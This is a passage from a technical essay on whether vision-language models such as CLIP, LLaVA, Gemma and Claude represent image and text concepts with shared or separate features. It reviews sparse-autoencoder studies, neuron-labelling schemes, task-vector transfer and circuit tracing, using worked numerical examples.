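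This objective does not reward the SAE for using the same feature for a picture and its caption. The reconstructions could be just as good if half the dictionary's features were used only for images and the other half only for captions.

### What researchers find

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on the embeddings of four models, including CLIP. The data came from COCO, a collection of photographs with captions. For each feature they calculated

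modality score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on captions)

A feature that fires only for images scores 1, one that fires only for captions scores 0, and one that fires equally for both scores 0.5. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1. Weighting each feature by its energy, meaning its average activation, made the clustering even stronger.

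Part of this pattern probably comes from the modality gap. Although training pulls matching images and captions together, the two kinds of embedding still occupy separate regions of the joint space. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that two images, or two captions, are on average closer to each other than an image is to a caption. To rebuild an image embedding, the SAE has to put it in the image region, and a feature that does this will fire for images and not for captions. Such a feature marks the modality and isn't half of a divided concept. The features whose directions best separated images from captions also tended to have very high energy, so the energy-weighted scores may exaggerate how many concepts have two features.

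A large number of one-modality features also doesn't show that they come in pairs. Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for pairs with a measure they call the BridgeScore:

Bᵢⱼ = E[ zᵢ(image) · zⱼ(caption) ] × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

The first factor averages the product of two activations over matched images and captions, and the second is the cosine similarity of the features' directions. Suppose an image feature and a caption feature for hearts fire together on 10% of the matched pairs, with strengths of 2 and 3, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58. Their score is 0.1 × 2 × 3 × 0.58 ≈ 0.35. High scores often linked one feature to a group of others. For example, an image feature for surfboards was linked to a cluster of related descriptions.

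The score averages raw products, so it favours common features. If the two heart features fired together on only 1% of pairs, they would score 0.035, however well they matched. The score is therefore better for finding a model's most active connections than for deciding whether a given concept is split.

Kaushik and colleagues give a formal definition of a modality-split dictionary. For every image and every caption, the active features must not overlap:

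supp(z_image) ∩ supp(z_caption) = ∅

Here supp(z) is the set of features with non-zero activations. Real SAEs don't satisfy this condition. When Kaushik and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on CLIP embeddings from COCO and tested it on 10,000 new image-caption pairs, 5,364 of its 8,192 features fired for at least one image and at least one caption. This is consistent with the modality scores, because a feature that fires for a thousand images and one caption counts as shared here but has a modality score near 1. The looser sense of "modality split", in which one concept has different features for images and for text, is more useful for studying a heart detector.

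### A split that the encoder creates

An SAE feature can fire for only one modality even if images and text match its direction equally well. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the two highest-scoring features for each input. On a picture of a heart, the heart feature scores 0.30 and the strongest other features score 0.50 and 0.20, so the SAE keeps it. On the caption "a heart", it again scores 0.30, but the strongest other features score 0.50 and 0.40, so the SAE sets it to zero. If this happens with every caption, the heart feature fires only on pictures and its modality score is 1.

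Papadimitriou and colleagues think this explains an apparent contradiction in their results. Most features fired almost exclusively for one modality, yet many of their directions did little better than chance when used to classify inputs as images or captions, especially in CLIP and AIMv2.

If the encoder causes part of the split, changing the encoder should change the size of the split. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an SAE around matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks the feature that best matches the input, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on what remains.

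For example, take a two-number embedding in which the first number marks images and the second marks cats. A picture of a cat is (10, 3), and the dictionary contains three directions:

| Feature | Direction | Score on (10, 3) | Score after subtracting "image" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Indoor photograph | (0.96, −0.28) | 8.76 | −0.84 |
| Cat | (0, 1) | 3 | 3 |

An encoder that chooses two features at once from these scores would choose "image" and "indoor photograph". Matching pursuit chooses "image", subtracts it, and then chooses "cat", which would also fire for a caption at (0, 1). An ordinary SAE learns separate encoder weights and might learn not to choose "indoor photograph" here, so the example shows only how the problem can arise.

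On COCO embeddings from CLIP, Costa and colleagues found that features from ordinary SAEs formed the usual clusters near 0 and 1, while matching pursuit gave a much flatter distribution, with many features in the middle. Matching pursuit was trained only on reconstruction, without information about which captions and images were paired, so the shared features didn't come from pressure to align the pairs. This is good evidence that the amount of splitting depends partly on the encoder.

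It is weaker evidence that those features represent shared concepts, because a feature that fires for dogs in images and for cars in captions could also have a modality score of 0.5. Costa and colleagues chose matching pursuit because it suits concepts arranged in a hierarchy. They didn't intend it as a generally superior SAE, and they acknowledge that it may suit other structures poorly.

### Training an SAE to share features

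Kaushik and colleagues changed the training objective. Their SAE processes an image embedding x and the embedding y of its caption together, and minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ √( zᵢ² + wᵢ² )

where z is the image's code, w is the caption's code and λ sets the weight of the last term, the group-sparse loss. This term makes sharing cheaper. If the image and the caption each activate a feature with strength 1, it adds 2λ when they use different features but only √2 λ ≈ 1.41λ when they use the same one. During training, the researchers also disabled a random set of features before TopK, always the same set for an image and its caption, so that both had to choose from the same remaining features.

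To check that a shared feature meant the same thing in both modalities, they used a separate CLIP model to measure the similarity of the images and captions that activated it. Many more features passed this check than in an ordinary SAE.

They also tested zero-shot classification on ImageNet, in which CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with captions that name the possible classes. Comparing SAE codes instead of embeddings shows how much of the alignment between images and captions survives in the features, since codes with no features in common have a similarity of zero. Accuracy was 0.303 with an ordinary SAE, 0.354 with the group-sparse loss, and 0.373 with both that loss and shared masking. CLIP's embeddings reach 0.686, so the best version recovered only about 18% of the accuracy that the ordinary SAE had lost, compared with 71% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

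The group-sparse SAE also learns a separate constant b₀ for each modality, which could absorb part of the modality gap. The study doesn't report how much of the improvement comes from these constants.

The objection to Materzyńska and colleagues' trained projections applies here too. Kaushik and colleagues trained the SAE to align pairs, so its success shows that CLIP's embeddings allow more sharing than an ordinary SAE finds, but not that CLIP itself uses the shared features.

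### What the existence theorem proves

Kaushik and colleagues also prove that a better-aligned dictionary exists. Their result applies to n matched pairs of image and caption embeddings, each pair with a cosine similarity above some positive number c. If a modality-split dictionary of p features can rebuild every embedding exactly from at most K features with non-negative activations, then a dictionary of p + n features can rebuild them all from at most K + 1, and every image shares at least one active feature with its caption.

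The proof splits one direction into two. In the simplest case, the image embedding is a single direction a and the caption embedding is a single direction t, with a cosine of 0.58 between them. One can write

t = 0.58 a + 0.81 r

where r is a new direction perpendicular to a. Adding r to the dictionary lets the caption use a, which the image already uses, so the two codes overlap.

This works for any two directions with a positive cosine, whatever they represent. In a real pair with many active features, a might stand for grass in the photograph and t for the word "baseball" in the caption. The grass feature would then count as shared under the proof.

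The proof may also add one feature for every pair. A dictionary of 8,192 features trained on 2.8 million pairs could grow to about 2.8 million features, enough to memorise the data. The overlap the proof guarantees between a pair's two codes can also be tiny. If each code has 32 equal activations, the proof's lower bound on their inner product is c / 32², or about 0.0003 when c is 0.3.

The theorem therefore rules out one argument for a real split, which is that aligned embeddings might have no exact sparse description with shared features. It provides little evidence about which features the network uses. The matching-pursuit result provides more because it came from a dictionary of ordinary size.

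### The same concept in different directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that an SAE splits concepts because the embeddings themselves differ. In their model, an image embedding x and its caption's embedding y have the same activations zᵢ but may have different directions for each concept:

x = Σ zᵢ φᵢ and y = Σ zᵢ ψᵢ

To estimate the directions, they trained one SAE on images and another on captions. They looked for pairs of features whose activations correlated across matched images and captions, and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between each pair's directions. The "baseball" pair had an activation correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42. The "policeman" pair had a distance of 0.50. In base and large versions of four model families, strongly correlated pairs had smaller distances, but the distances didn't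 approach zero even for correlations of 0.8 or more.

If the image and caption directions for a concept do differ, a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations more accurately by giving each direction its own feature. Lee and colleagues prove that this minimises the error to leading order when activations are very sparse and the dictionary has at least two features per concept. With a smaller dictionary, some directions have to share a feature. When all concepts are equally strong, the directions that share a feature tend to be close in angle, and they may belong to different concepts.

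The proof assumes that the image and text directions differ, so it can't establish that they do. It shows that if they differ, we should expect an SAE to learn separate image and text features.

Their analysis of the group-sparse loss shows what merging costs. Take the cosine of 0.58 for baseball and fix the activation at 1. With two features, each direction has its own column, the reconstruction is perfect and the penalty is 2λ. With one feature, the best direction lies halfway between the two. Its cosine with each is √((1 + 0.58) / 2) ≈ 0.89, so both inputs activate it at 0.89, and the squared error is 1 − 0.89² ≈ 0.21 for each modality. The penalty is √(0.89² + 0.89²) λ ≈ 1.26λ. Merging is better when

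0.42 + 1.26λ < 2λ

which happens above λ ≈ 0.57. Above about 1.26, the penalty is so large that the best solution leaves the feature inactive for both modalities.

These thresholds shrink with the activations. If 32 equal, perpendicular features make up an embedding of length 1, each activation is about 0.18, and the threshold for baseball falls to about 0.10. Kaushik and colleagues used a lower value for CLIP, λ = 0.05. By this rough calculation, their loss would leave baseball split and merge only pairs with a cosine above about 0.82. Their modest gain on ImageNet is therefore consistent with Lee and colleagues' account.

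### What the retrieval results add

Lee and colleagues' alternative is to train the two SAEs separately and match their features afterwards by correlation, without changing any directions. They compared this with SAEs trained on both modalities, including one with the group-sparse loss. Image-to-text Recall@1 is the percentage of images for which the right caption ranks first. In the main test, on CLIP ViT-B/32 with K = 32, separate SAEs reached 16.0 and the group-sparse SAE 7.1, but the group-sparse SAE was slightly better at zero-shot classification. The difference depends on the model and on K, the number of active features:

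| Model and K | Recall@1, group-sparse | Recall@1, separate and matched | ImageNet, group-sparse | ImageNet, separate and matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, K = 16 | 5.1 | 13.3 | 20.3 | 22.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, K = 32 | 7.1 | 16.0 | 26.6 | 25.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, K = 64 | 11.8 | 11.2 | 33.0 | 19.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, K = 32 | 14.2 | 22.6 | 45.0 | 35.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, K = 32 | 10.1 | 21.0 | 34.3 | 29.2 |
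| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, K = 32 | 23.7 | 27.4 | 53.9 | 42.4 |

The results show that matching features afterwards is often a good method for retrieval, but they are weak evidence about whether CLIP's image and text directions differ. Separate SAEs usually do better on retrieval and worse on classification, and at K = 64 they also do slightly worse on image-to-text Recall@1. If keeping the directions apart simply described CLIP more accurately, we might expect separate SAEs to do better on both tasks. The matching step uses only correlations, so it would also work if the directions were identical.

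The ordinary shared SAEs in the same experiments also show that the split is far from complete. The shared SAE for OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, trained without any alignment loss, classified 50.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The separate SAEs scored 0.1% before matching, which is chance.

### Is a distance of 0.42 more than noise?

An SAE only estimates a direction, and two imperfect estimates of the same direction will differ. Suppose baseball has a single direction in CLIP, and each SAE's estimate has a cosine of 0.76 with it. If the two errors are unrelated, the estimates have a cosine of 0.76² ≈ 0.58 with each other, which is a distance of 0.42, so estimation error alone could produce the published figure.

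Whether the split is in the network depends on how much a feature's direction would change if one retrained the SAE on the same modality with a different random seed. Lee and colleagues don't report this. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured agreement between seeds using five SAEs, each with 4,096 features, trained on SigLIP2 embeddings. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize total similarity. The average cosine similarity between paired features was 0.16 over all features, but 0.92 over the 512 with the most energy, which account for about 99% of all activation.

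If the baseball feature were as stable as those 512 features, noise would explain a distance of only about 0.08, and dividing out the noise would raise the cosine between modalities from 0.58 to 0.58 / 0.92 ≈ 0.63. If the baseball feature were as unstable as the average feature, a distance of 0.42 would not be unusual. Instability is a bigger concern for a heart feature than for baseball, which is common in COCO. Papadimitriou and colleagues mention a feature that responds to Valentine's Day hearts among the rare features that are coherent but unstable.

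The 0.92 isn't a fair baseline either, because it comes from features paired by the similarity of their directions. Lee and colleagues paired features by correlated activations, which allows their directions to be farther apart. COCO would allow a better comparison because it has several captions for each photograph. One could train an SAE on the first caption of each photograph and another on the second, pair their features by correlation, and measure the distances between their directions. Any difference would come from the method, or from captions that mention different things, rather than from modality. Comparing two image SAEs as well would show whether images are noisier than captions.

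Captions also omit things that the image shows, which matters for Lee and colleagues' argument from the modality gap. They prove that if matched embeddings have an average cosine below 1, at least one concept must have different directions in the two modalities. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts with the same strengths. Suppose each concept has a single direction for both modalities, and a photograph shows a heart on a table but its caption mentions only the heart. If the two directions are perpendicular and the concepts are equally strong, the image embedding is heart + table and the caption embedding is heart. Their cosine is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, although the heart has the same direction in both.

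Lee and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial embeddings with known directions. When matching directions were close but not identical, a shared SAE often merged them, and separate SAEs recovered them better. The shared SAE did better when the directions were identical. The same data could calibrate the measurement on CLIP by showing how far apart the matched features of two separately trained SAEs are when the true distance is zero.

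### Dictionary size, splitting and absorption

A direction can also depend on what else is in the dictionary. In feature splitting, a larger SAE learns several narrower features where a small SAE learned one broad feature. In absorption, a broad feature fails to fire on some inputs where it should, because a narrow feature fires there instead.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example from an SAE trained on text embeddings. With a dictionary of 512 features, one feature for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of the test inputs with the prefix "ab". With a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding feature fired on only 24% of them, and a new "ab" feature fired on 87%. The new feature's direction was a mixture of two features from a much larger SAE, about 0.85 of "ab" plus 0.36 of "a".

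A mixture like this could make one concept look like two. Photographs of baseball usually include grass and uniforms, while captions might mention a player or a game. An image SAE could mix grass into its baseball direction, and a caption SAE could mix in "player". The two directions would then differ even if CLIP had a single direction for baseball itself. A shared SAE could also split a broad heart feature into "heart in a picture" and "heart in a caption", just as it might split food into fruit and bread.

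Some SAE features are consistent despite these effects. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on embeddings from two large text models. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature SAE had a match, meaning a cosine of at least 0.7, in all five larger SAEs. Fewer directions matched when the training data changed, between 26% and 59%, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation.

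By that standard, the image and caption directions for baseball don't match, since their cosine is 0.58. But about 30% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries also lack a match in at least one larger SAE, even when the modality stays the same. A single failed match is therefore weak evidence of a split. The evidence would be stronger if the heart's image direction matched across image SAEs of different sizes, its caption direction matched across caption SAEs of different sizes, and the two never matched each other.

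The number of active features, K, needs the same check. Peng and colleagues found that the feature for "a" got worse at detecting its prefix as the dictionary grew, then better again in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones, so too small a K may cause much of the splitting. Kaushik and colleagues' results on CLIP also suggest this. With a dictionary of 8,192, raising K from 16 to 64 increased the ordinary SAE's zero-shot accuracy from 0.276 to 0.304. With K fixed at 64, enlarging the dictionary from 2,048 to 8,192 lowered accuracy from 0.357 to 0.304. An apparent split is worth reporting only if it persists over a range of dictionary sizes and values of K.

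### Networks with random weights

An SAE can find interpretable features even in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, and the features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained models. The inputs have structure, and a random network preserves some of it. Patching searches by Makelov and colleagues and by Sutter and colleagues also succeeded on random weights.

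The same control for CLIP would train an SAE on embeddings from untrained image and text encoders. These encoders haven't been trained to place a picture of a heart near the caption "a heart", so the SAE's features should split strongly by modality. If they do, the modality scores of a trained CLIP aren't enough to show that it learned to represent pictured and described things separately. The split may remain because the two encoders' embeddings started far apart and training only partly aligned them.

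Matched pairs are more likely to distinguish the trained model from the random one. An untrained model could produce some correlated pairs, because photographs of baseball resemble one another and so do captions about it, but nothing would make the two directions in a pair point the same way. Unrelated directions in a 512-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.58 is better evidence that training partly merged the concept than that it split it.

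### From directions to circuits

CLIP's image and text encoders would be separate networks even if both represented baseball with exactly the same output direction. A distance of 0.42 between output directions therefore measures how well the encoders agree, not whether they share components.

In a vision-language decoder, pictures and token text can share components, and finding a different direction for each wouldn't show that they use different circuits. Suppose a single neuron detects hearts in both modalities and adds a vector u of length 1. Other parts of the decoder add details that accompany hearts in pictures, as a vector of length 0.85 perpendicular to u. For token text, they add another vector of length 0.85, perpendicular to both. The cosine between the two totals is 1 / (1 + 0.85²) ≈ 0.58. An SAE would find two directions as far apart as those for baseball, although the same neuron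 detects hearts in both modalities.

Intervening on the components that produce the features could show whether the split is in the network. The researcher first trains an SAE on one decoder layer's activations for both pictures and typed words, and finds the image feature and the text feature for hearts. She then traces each feature back to the components that produce it and replaces their activations with those from a matched input without a heart.

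| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Replacing one set lowers only the image feature, and replacing the other lowers only the text feature | Separate circuits up to this layer |
| Replacing one set lowers both features, and no part of it lowers just one | A shared detector, despite the different directions |
| Each replacement lowers both features by similar amounts, and so do replacements for an unrelated concept | General damage, or a poor choice of components |

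A researcher should measure the features' activations before TopK, because a small drop in activation could push a feature below the cutoff and look like a complete loss. Repeating the test with SAEs trained from several seeds, and on networks with planted circuits, would also help.

Another intervention tests whether later layers distinguish the two features. In a run on a picture of a heart, the researcher replaces the image feature with the text feature at the same strength:

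h′ = h + z ( f_text − f_image )

Here z is the image feature's activation. If the model still recognises the heart, later layers may treat the two features alike. But when their directions have a cosine of 0.58, the replacement keeps 58% of the original component along the image feature's direction, which may be enough for the model to recognise the heart. A control inserts an arbitrary direction that also has a cosine of 0.58 with the image feature. The two features count as interchangeable only if the text feature works better than this control. Circuit tracing, covered in the next section, can also reveal features that respond to both forms.

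CLIP's final embedding has no later layers, but researchers can still steer it. Lee and colleagues added an image SAE's direction for an object to the embeddings of photographs without that object, then searched for the nearest images. Their matched features retrieved photographs of the object more reliably than the shared SAEs' features. If the caption SAE's direction worked equally well in the same test, the difference between the two directions would matter little for this kind of retrieval. If it worked worse, and a second image SAE's direction worked as well as the first, the difference would be real and relevant to how CLIP compares images. That result still wouldn't show which components inside the image encoder detect the object.

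## Do image and text processing meet in a shared representation?

Images and text can enter a network by separate routes and still activate the same detector for hearts later. Researchers have looked for such shared representations in two ways. Some recorded which inputs activate a neuron or feature, which is fairly weak evidence. Others changed the activations and checked whether the output changed as it should if the representation is shared.

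### Sorting neurons by what activates them

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, sorted the 352,256 MLP neurons in the language decoder of LLaVA 1.5. They used 23,000 photographs, each paired with a detailed description that supplied the text tokens. They rescaled each neuron's activations to a maximum of 10, then examined the 50 photograph-description pairs that activated it most.

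In each pair, the image counted as activating the neuron if more than four image tokens scored above 2, and the description counted if more than two text tokens scored above 3. A pair was visual if only the image activated the neuron, text if only the description did, multimodal if both did, and unknown if neither did. A neuron's probability of being visual is the share of its 50 pairs that are visual, and likewise for the other types.

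When a label required a probability above 80%, 5.4% of neurons were visual, 14.2% text, 5.5% multimodal and 5.7% unknown. The other 69% didn't meet that threshold for any type.

The thresholds affect these proportions. Suppose a heart neuron scores 10 on the word "heart" and 2.5 on the patches of a drawn heart. If the description contains the word three times, the pair is multimodal, but raising the image threshold from 2 to 3, to match the text threshold, would make it a text pair. If the description contains "heart" only once, the pair counts as visual under the original thresholds, even though the neuron responds most strongly to the word.

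The text activations may also depend on the image. LLaVA normally receives the image first, so the description's tokens can include information from the image patches. A neuron that fires at the word "doughnuts" may be responding partly to the doughnuts in the photograph. Presenting the descriptions without photographs would separate the effect of the text from that of the image.

Xu and colleagues also removed the neurons with at least a 60% probability of being unknown, about 14.6% of all neurons, and accuracy on questions about images fell from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 54.3%. The unknown neurons therefore matter less than average, but they still contribute. The other labels could be tested by removing the visual neurons and the text neurons separately, and measuring performance on both pictures and typed questions each time.

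To see where each type occurs, the researchers took the 3% of neurons most likely to belong to it. Visual and text neurons were most common in the early and middle layers, and multimodal neurons in the late layers. The trends were similar in InternVL 2.5.

### Scoring CLIP's features

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, sorted features of CLIP's final embeddings by a Modality Dominance Score. "Text" here again means captions. For m matched images and captions, the score is

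R = (1/m) Σᵢ [ zᵢ(image) / ( zᵢ(image) + zᵢ(caption) ) ]

where z is the feature's activation. A feature counts as image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for all features, and text-dominant if it is more than one standard deviation below. The rest are cross-modal.

These cutoffs largely determine the proportions. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 68% of features will be cross-modal, whatever the average is. The labels are also relative to the average, and CLIP's scores lean towards text. If the average were 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.08, a feature equally active for images and captions would score 0.50 and count as image-dominant.

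The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Papadimitriou and colleagues average activations over all images and all captions before dividing, while Yan and colleagues divide for each pair and then average. Suppose a feature has activations of 9 for the image and 1 for the caption in one pair, and 0.1 and 0.9 in each of nine others. The first method gives 9.9 / (9.9 + 9.1) ≈ 0.52, which suggests a shared feature. The second gives (0.9 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.18, which suggests a text feature.

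Yan and colleagues tested the labels by setting each group of features to zero and measuring the average probability of the original gender label for images and texts about men and women.

| Input | Nothing removed | Image-dominant features removed | Text-dominant features removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.834 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.815 |
| Texts | 0.709 | 0.709 | 0.639 | 0.699 |

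The way the groups are defined makes this apparent double dissociation likely in advance, because setting a feature to zero has little effect on caption processing if captions barely activate it. Since CLIP's two encoders are separate networks, a cross-modal feature isn't evidence of a shared circuit.

### Image tokens that resemble words

In a vision-language decoder, researchers can directly compare the activations for images and text. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compares the top 1% of SAE features for the image and the text of the same ImageNet class in LLaVA 1.5. The two sets overlapped for most of the classes examined, a result the paper describes as preliminary and qualitative. Some features may be active for almost any input, so a useful baseline would be the overlap between an image of one class and the text of another.

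*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* compares 1,000 photographs with their captions, which enter the decoder as text tokens. In both LLaVA and Chameleon, another vision-language model, activations were more similar for matching pairs than for mismatched ones. The study also uses the logit lens, which applies a model's final word-scoring step to activations from an earlier layer. For patches of plain red, green, blue or black in LLaVA, the highest-scoring word was the name of the colour up to about 20% of the time in the intermediate layers. This is far above chance, given the size of the vocabulary, but for most patches the highest-scoring word was not the colour's name.

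The resemblance doesn't appear in every model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connects an image encoder to a language model and reads the image tokens with SAEs trained on text. In Gemma, the image tokens came to match the text patterns in the later layers, much as Nikankin and colleagues found in other models, but in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct they did not. When the connecting layer was also trained to fit the text SAEs, the match appeared immediately in all the models. The depth at which pictures start to resemble text therefore depends partly on how the connecting layer is trained. The failure in LLaMA could also come from its SAEs rather than the model.

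Resemblance alone doesn't show that a model uses the shared part of its activations, so stronger evidence has to come from interventions.

### Neurons that turn pictures into words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, a single linear layer connects BEIT, an image encoder trained without any text, to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. Training this layer left GPT-J's weights unchanged.

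The researchers first checked whether the linear layer already translates pictures into words. They listed the vocabulary tokens closest to its outputs and scored how well these matched the image. The outputs scored 19.17, no better than random vectors (19.22), while GPT-J's captions scored 23.62. Any translation therefore had to happen inside GPT-J.

To find the neurons responsible, they scored each one by its contribution to a noun in the caption:

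score = Z · ∂y/∂Z

Here Z is the neuron's value before its activation function and y is the logit of the noun. The researchers then used each neuron's outgoing weights to find the words it promotes. One neuron in layer 14 responds to horses in images and promotes "horses", "racing" and "ponies". The words from the top neurons scored 23.43 against the matching images, compared with 21.74 when they paired images and neurons at random. These scores cover only the half of the top neurons whose words were mostly readable English.

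Ablating the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had little effect. A large drop is unsurprising because the neurons were chosen for their estimated effect on that noun, but it confirms that the estimates were roughly right.

GPT-J's weights never changed after its training on text, so image processing reuses neurons that developed for text. But the experiments don't show that the horse neuron also fires when GPT-J reads the typed word "horse". The neuron may only help GPT-J produce the word.

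### Moving colours and tasks between modalities

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* tests whether Chameleon can use a word's representation in place of a picture's. The researchers showed it an image with two colours and asked what they were. At the patches of one colour, from a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the activations with

(output vector of the new colour word) − (output vector of the old colour word)

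The model uses a word's output vector to score that word as the next token. If an image shows red and blue, the researchers might try to turn red into green by inserting the vector for "green". This could also make the model output "green" without changing how it represents the image. The second colour controls for this, because a general bias towards "green" should affect the answer for blue too.

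The study tested 48 combinations and concluded that such interventions reliably change the output as intended. Chameleon can therefore use colour information at image positions when that information is in the format of output words. But the inserted vectors aren't the activations that a typed colour word produces, so the experiment doesn't show that the model processes typed "green" and a green patch with the same components.

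Luo and colleagues transferred representations of whole tasks instead of concepts. A model might see five typed examples, such as "Greece : Athens", and then have to name the capital of another country represented by an image. They took the activation at the delimiter before the answer in the text examples, called it a task vector, and inserted it at the matching position in a run on the image alone. They chose the layer using validation examples. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks.

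| Model | Most common answer | Typed examples in the prompt | Task vector from typed examples | Task vector from the original language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14% | 18% | 32% | 37% |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 14% | 9% | 31% | not tested |
| Idefics2 | 14% | 18% | 51% | 52% |

The last column uses vectors from the language model on which each vision-language model was built. These vectors worked slightly better, even though that language model had learned only from text. In Idefics2, the vector from typed examples also did better than putting image examples in the prompt, which reached 43%. The gains were uneven. For LLaVA-1.5, the vector did no better than always giving the most common answer when the task was to name an animal's young or the flavour of a food.

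A task vector holds something like "name the capital", but the model still has to recognise the country from the image. When Luo and colleagues plotted activations from a middle layer of Idefics2, the task vectors grouped mostly by task, while the image and text tokens of the examples remained separate by modality. So a model can represent a task in the same way for both modalities while representing image and text content separately.

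### Tracing a picture of Mars

GPT-J, LLaVA 1.5 and Idefics2 are old models. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced individual features through Gemma-3-4B, a newer model with 34 decoder layers.

The researchers replaced each MLP block with a transcoder, which works like an SAE but learns to predict the MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. Each transcoder has 163,840 features and keeps the 48 most active. Because each feature adds its own direction to the output, the researchers can calculate its effect on features in later layers after freezing the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at their values for one prompt. The effect of a source feature on a target feature is the source's activation times the weight of the route between them. For example, if a "planet" feature has an activation of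 3 and the weight to a "Mars" feature is 0.4, it contributes 1.2 to the Mars feature's input.

The transcoder never matches the MLP perfectly, so the graph also contains error nodes, which hold the difference between the two outputs. Suppose other features contribute 0.5 to the Mars feature and error nodes contribute 0.8. The total is 2.5, of which 0.8 can't be interpreted.

Gemma received a picture of Mars and the text prompt "This is the planet". In the resulting graph, image tokens activate visual features such as a general planet detector. These feed into more specific visual features, and eventually into a joint feature for both the planet's appearance and the word "Mars". The joint feature contributes most to the model's answer. Planet features also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, though the picture contains neither.

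To test the circuit, Yang and colleagues set selected features to new values, much as Zhou rescaled SAE features. They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the ones they had found in a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer both switched to Earth.

This is good evidence that the visual features drive the joint feature and the answer on that prompt, but it doesn't show that the typed word "Mars" uses the same joint feature. A feature that promotes the answer "Mars" would look similar, since it would fire just before the word in text and just before the answer about the picture. A stronger test would suppress the joint feature on both the picture prompt and a typed clue with no picture.

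### What the tracing leaves out

Yang and colleagues measure the transcoders' error by the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average squared error / variance of the MLP's output

An FVU of 0.25 would mean that the transcoder leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. The researchers publish the FVU values only as curves. Transcoders trained on both images and text had lower values than those trained on text alone, most clearly in the middle layers. But the researchers measured each version on its own kind of data, so the values may be lower only because the outputs for images are easier to predict.

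Even exact values wouldn't show how much of the answer "Mars" remains unexplained, because the size of an error doesn't determine how much it affects the answer. The share of the answer's logit that comes from error nodes would be more useful. The researchers also drop minor nodes once the graph covers 80% of the cumulative influence, and they ran the interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a token attended to the picture.

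Errors could also affect how deep in the network image and text processing appear to meet. If the transcoders miss an early feature that images and text share, its effect goes into the error nodes and the graph shows only separate routes. A transcoder, like an SAE, can also split a single concept into separate image and text features.

There are few examples, and people selected and grouped the features by hand. Besides Mars, the supplement to *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* covers a sea otter, a simple sum and a hand with six fingers. For the hand, a visual hand feature activated features for the number five, and the model answered "5". To interpret features, the researchers added 20 to 100 images related to the picture they were tracing, such as 30 images of sea otters. The added images make features easier to label, but they make "sea otter" a likely label for any feature that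 responds to brown fur. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the manual work makes quantitative evaluation difficult, and that they studied only one model.

### Drawings made of typed characters

*Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025), a study from Anthropic, found shared features in Claude models that received only text as input. The researchers gave the models faces drawn in ASCII art, which arranges typed characters into a picture, and in SVG, which is code that describes shapes, such as a black circle at a certain position. They removed any comments that named the parts of the drawing.

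An SAE on a middle layer of Claude Haiku 3.5 had a feature that fired for eyes in ASCII faces, eyes in SVG faces and descriptions of eyes in several languages. The feature depended on context, so an "@" alone didn't activate it, but an "@" after the first lines of an ASCII head did. In SVG, the circle for an eye activated the feature only after a larger circle had established the face. In another experiment, moving the mouth away from the eyes in a drawing of a dog made a "mouth" feature fire most strongly on the dog's red collar.

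Tarng and colleagues also steered Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model by strengthening or weakening features while it drew. Weakening a "say smile" feature turned the smile on an SVG face into a frown, and a smaller change gave a straight mouth. Strengthening "say cat" added ears and whiskers. The researchers call these results preliminary and haven't studied how the features become active, so separate early circuits for ASCII, SVG and prose could all feed the same eye feature.

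Tarng and colleagues use "visual" to describe content, such as the shape and position of an eye, while Yang and colleagues mostly use it for features that respond to image tokens. If a heart feature fires for pictures but not for the word "heart", a researcher could test it on a heart drawn in ASCII characters. If it fires there too, it responds to the shape rather than the modality.

### How deep is the meeting point?

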